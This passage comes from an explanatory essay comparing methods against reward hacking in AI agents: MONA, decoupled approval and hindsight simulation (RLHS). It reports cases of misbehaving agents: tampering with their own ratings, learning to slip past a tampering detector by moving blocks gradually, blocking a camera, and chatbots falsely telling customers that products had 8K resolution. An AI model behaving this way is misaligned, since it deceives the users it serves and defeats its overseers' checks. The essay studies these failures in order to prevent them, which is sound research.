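Heath has begun to test approval from trained models in Camera Dropbox. One classifier predicted whether the agent would behave as intended, another predicted whether it would hack, and the approval was the difference between the two. The best reported run with this approval showed no hacking, but the agent did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with exact approval. The cause of the failures isn't clear, because training lasted only 1,536 steps instead of about a million and the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent much. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack,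 so the run is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe. Heath leaves approval from simulated outcomes to future work.

### When the agent can change its own rating

Even with one-step training, an agent can gain by tampering with the rating of its current step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) presents a remedy for one form of this tampering. Suppose an agent can either work or press a button that adds 10 to whatever rating the overseer enters. The overseer rates working 1 and pressing the button 0. If the rating is for the action just taken, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press.

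With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the overseer rates the other. If the agent presses the button half the time, the average rating goes up by 5 whichever action the overseer rates. Working then gets 6 on average and pressing gets 5, so working keeps its true lead of 1.

The same reasoning works for any policy trained by gradient updates. Let $k$ be the rated action, $\delta(s,k)$ its true rating and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The update is proportional to

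$$\left(\delta(s,k) + c\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. Because $c$ depends on the action carried out and not on $k$, its average contribution is $\mathbb{E}[c]$ times $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$, and the second factor is always zero. The proof requires tampering to add the same amount to every action's rating. It doesn't cover an agent that persuades the overseer to like button-pressing in particular.

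Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The simulation stored each agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards to estimate expected returns.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
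| One-step, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| One-step, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with rewards the agent can't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Training one step at a time removed most of the tampering. Agents trained this way no longer went out of their way to reach the blocks and moved only those they came across while collecting apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling lowered the rate from 26% to 12%.

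Penalizing detected tampering did not stop the agent from tampering. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The detector was in effect a learned legitimacy check, and training over whole episodes taught the agent to get around it.

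Decoupling keeps an agent from corrupting its ratings, but it can't correct a rating that measures the wrong thing. Even if the frozen model in the loan task had rated a different summary from the one the agent used, summaries that conveyed nationality would still have scored highest.

### Good moves that nobody foresees

MONA can't prevent a hack that fits within one step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output, without solving the problem. To guard against this, Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm by itself. They don't know how small the steps would have to be for an agent far more capable than people.

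A developer can also choose a horizon between the two methods, so that rewards count for the next few steps and approval covers the rest. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and multi-step hacks more likely. When Farquhar and colleagues changed Camera Dropbox so that blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could look further ahead without hacking. In practice, a developer won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. In a three-step task Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

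The main drawback of MONA is that an agent can't easily learn good moves that its overseer wouldn't expect to work. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played such a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only later that it was brilliant. An overseer rating the move in advance would probably have given it a low score. MONA can miss smaller discoveries for the same reason. If the booking agent tries a new way of explaining fees, ordinary training can base the reward on whether customers understood it, but MONA's overseer has to predict whether they will.

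In Go the reward is exact, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward is flawed, a strange move with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and an overseer who doesn't understand the move can't tell which. Training with MONA avoids the exploits but also misses the brilliant moves. In the programming task this improved the real results, because the strategies that ordinary training had discovered were worthless.

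Move 37 was legal, so it would have passed a legitimacy check. But such a check can't identify the best legal move without an outcome reward over the whole game, and in a task where that reward is flawed, using one would bring back the risk of multi-step hacking.

MONA's agents aren't limited to imitating their overseers. If the approval is the expected return when an expert takes over after the step, an agent that always picks the step with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval does at least as well as the expert. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. However, both results measure performance by the reward as written. In Camera Dropbox, an optimal expert for the written reward would block the camera, so a one-step agent trained on perfect forecasts of that expert's return would learn to block it too.

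Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of January 2025, because they thought developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

### Showing raters the consequences

Asking for forecasts also has a weakness that MONA doesn't address: an AI system can influence what its rater expects. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that raters should see what a piece of advice leads to before they judge it. Since real consequences are slow to appear and may be harmful, its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has a language model simulate them.

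Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution. Let $s$ be the facts about the products, $z$ the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and $U(s,z)$ the expected benefit of what the customer then does. The two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\left[U(s,z)\right],$$

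where $b$ is the customer's belief about the products and $P$ is the simulator's, based on its own information $w$. The chatbot can raise the first value by making the customer believe something false. It can't raise the second this way, because $w$ doesn't include the conversation. A false claim still affects what the customer buys, but the simulation then shows that the product doesn't meet the requirement. The simulator may be wrong about the products, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

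Liang and colleagues trained small open models to advise simulated customers about products, restaurants and courses. When a model learned from ratings given right after the conversation, customers were more satisfied but benefited less, and in the shopping task the benefit fell below zero. One such model claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. A model trained on ratings given in hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it.

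The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots. They scored benefit as −1 for a purchase that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. They counted buyers as regretting a purchase if they chose to return it.

| Feedback in training | Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after | Average benefit | Regret rate |
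|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. The effect was much smaller on a separate test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The hindsight-trained model scored 0.667, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the original model 0.685, where lower is better.

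Farquhar and colleagues respond that sycophancy is a single-step hack and that hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible again, as in the loan task with rollouts. They would keep asking raters for forecasts and counter misleading answers in other ways, such as giving raters better help checking them.

The two experiments are compatible because they involve different faults. In the shop, the customer's forecast was at fault. The outcome was a good measure, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the chatbot can't change that. In the loan task, the outcome measure was at fault because it rewarded decisions based on nationality, and showing raters that a decision had matched the data would only have misled them. Hindsight therefore works better when results are more trustworthy than people's expectations, and foresight works better when the agent can get good results by means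 that nobody wants.

A legitimacy check could also have caught the chatbot's false claims. The chatbot had a table of the products' features, so a judge could have compared each claim with the table without simulating a purchase. If the table didn't list a television's resolution and the chatbot promised 8K anyway, the claim would fail even if it turned out to be true, whereas a rater who saw only the good outcome might reward it. But an accurate reply that left out a serious drawback would pass, unless the standard also required the chatbot to mention it. A simulated purchase could reveal the drawback even if nobody had thought to write that rule.
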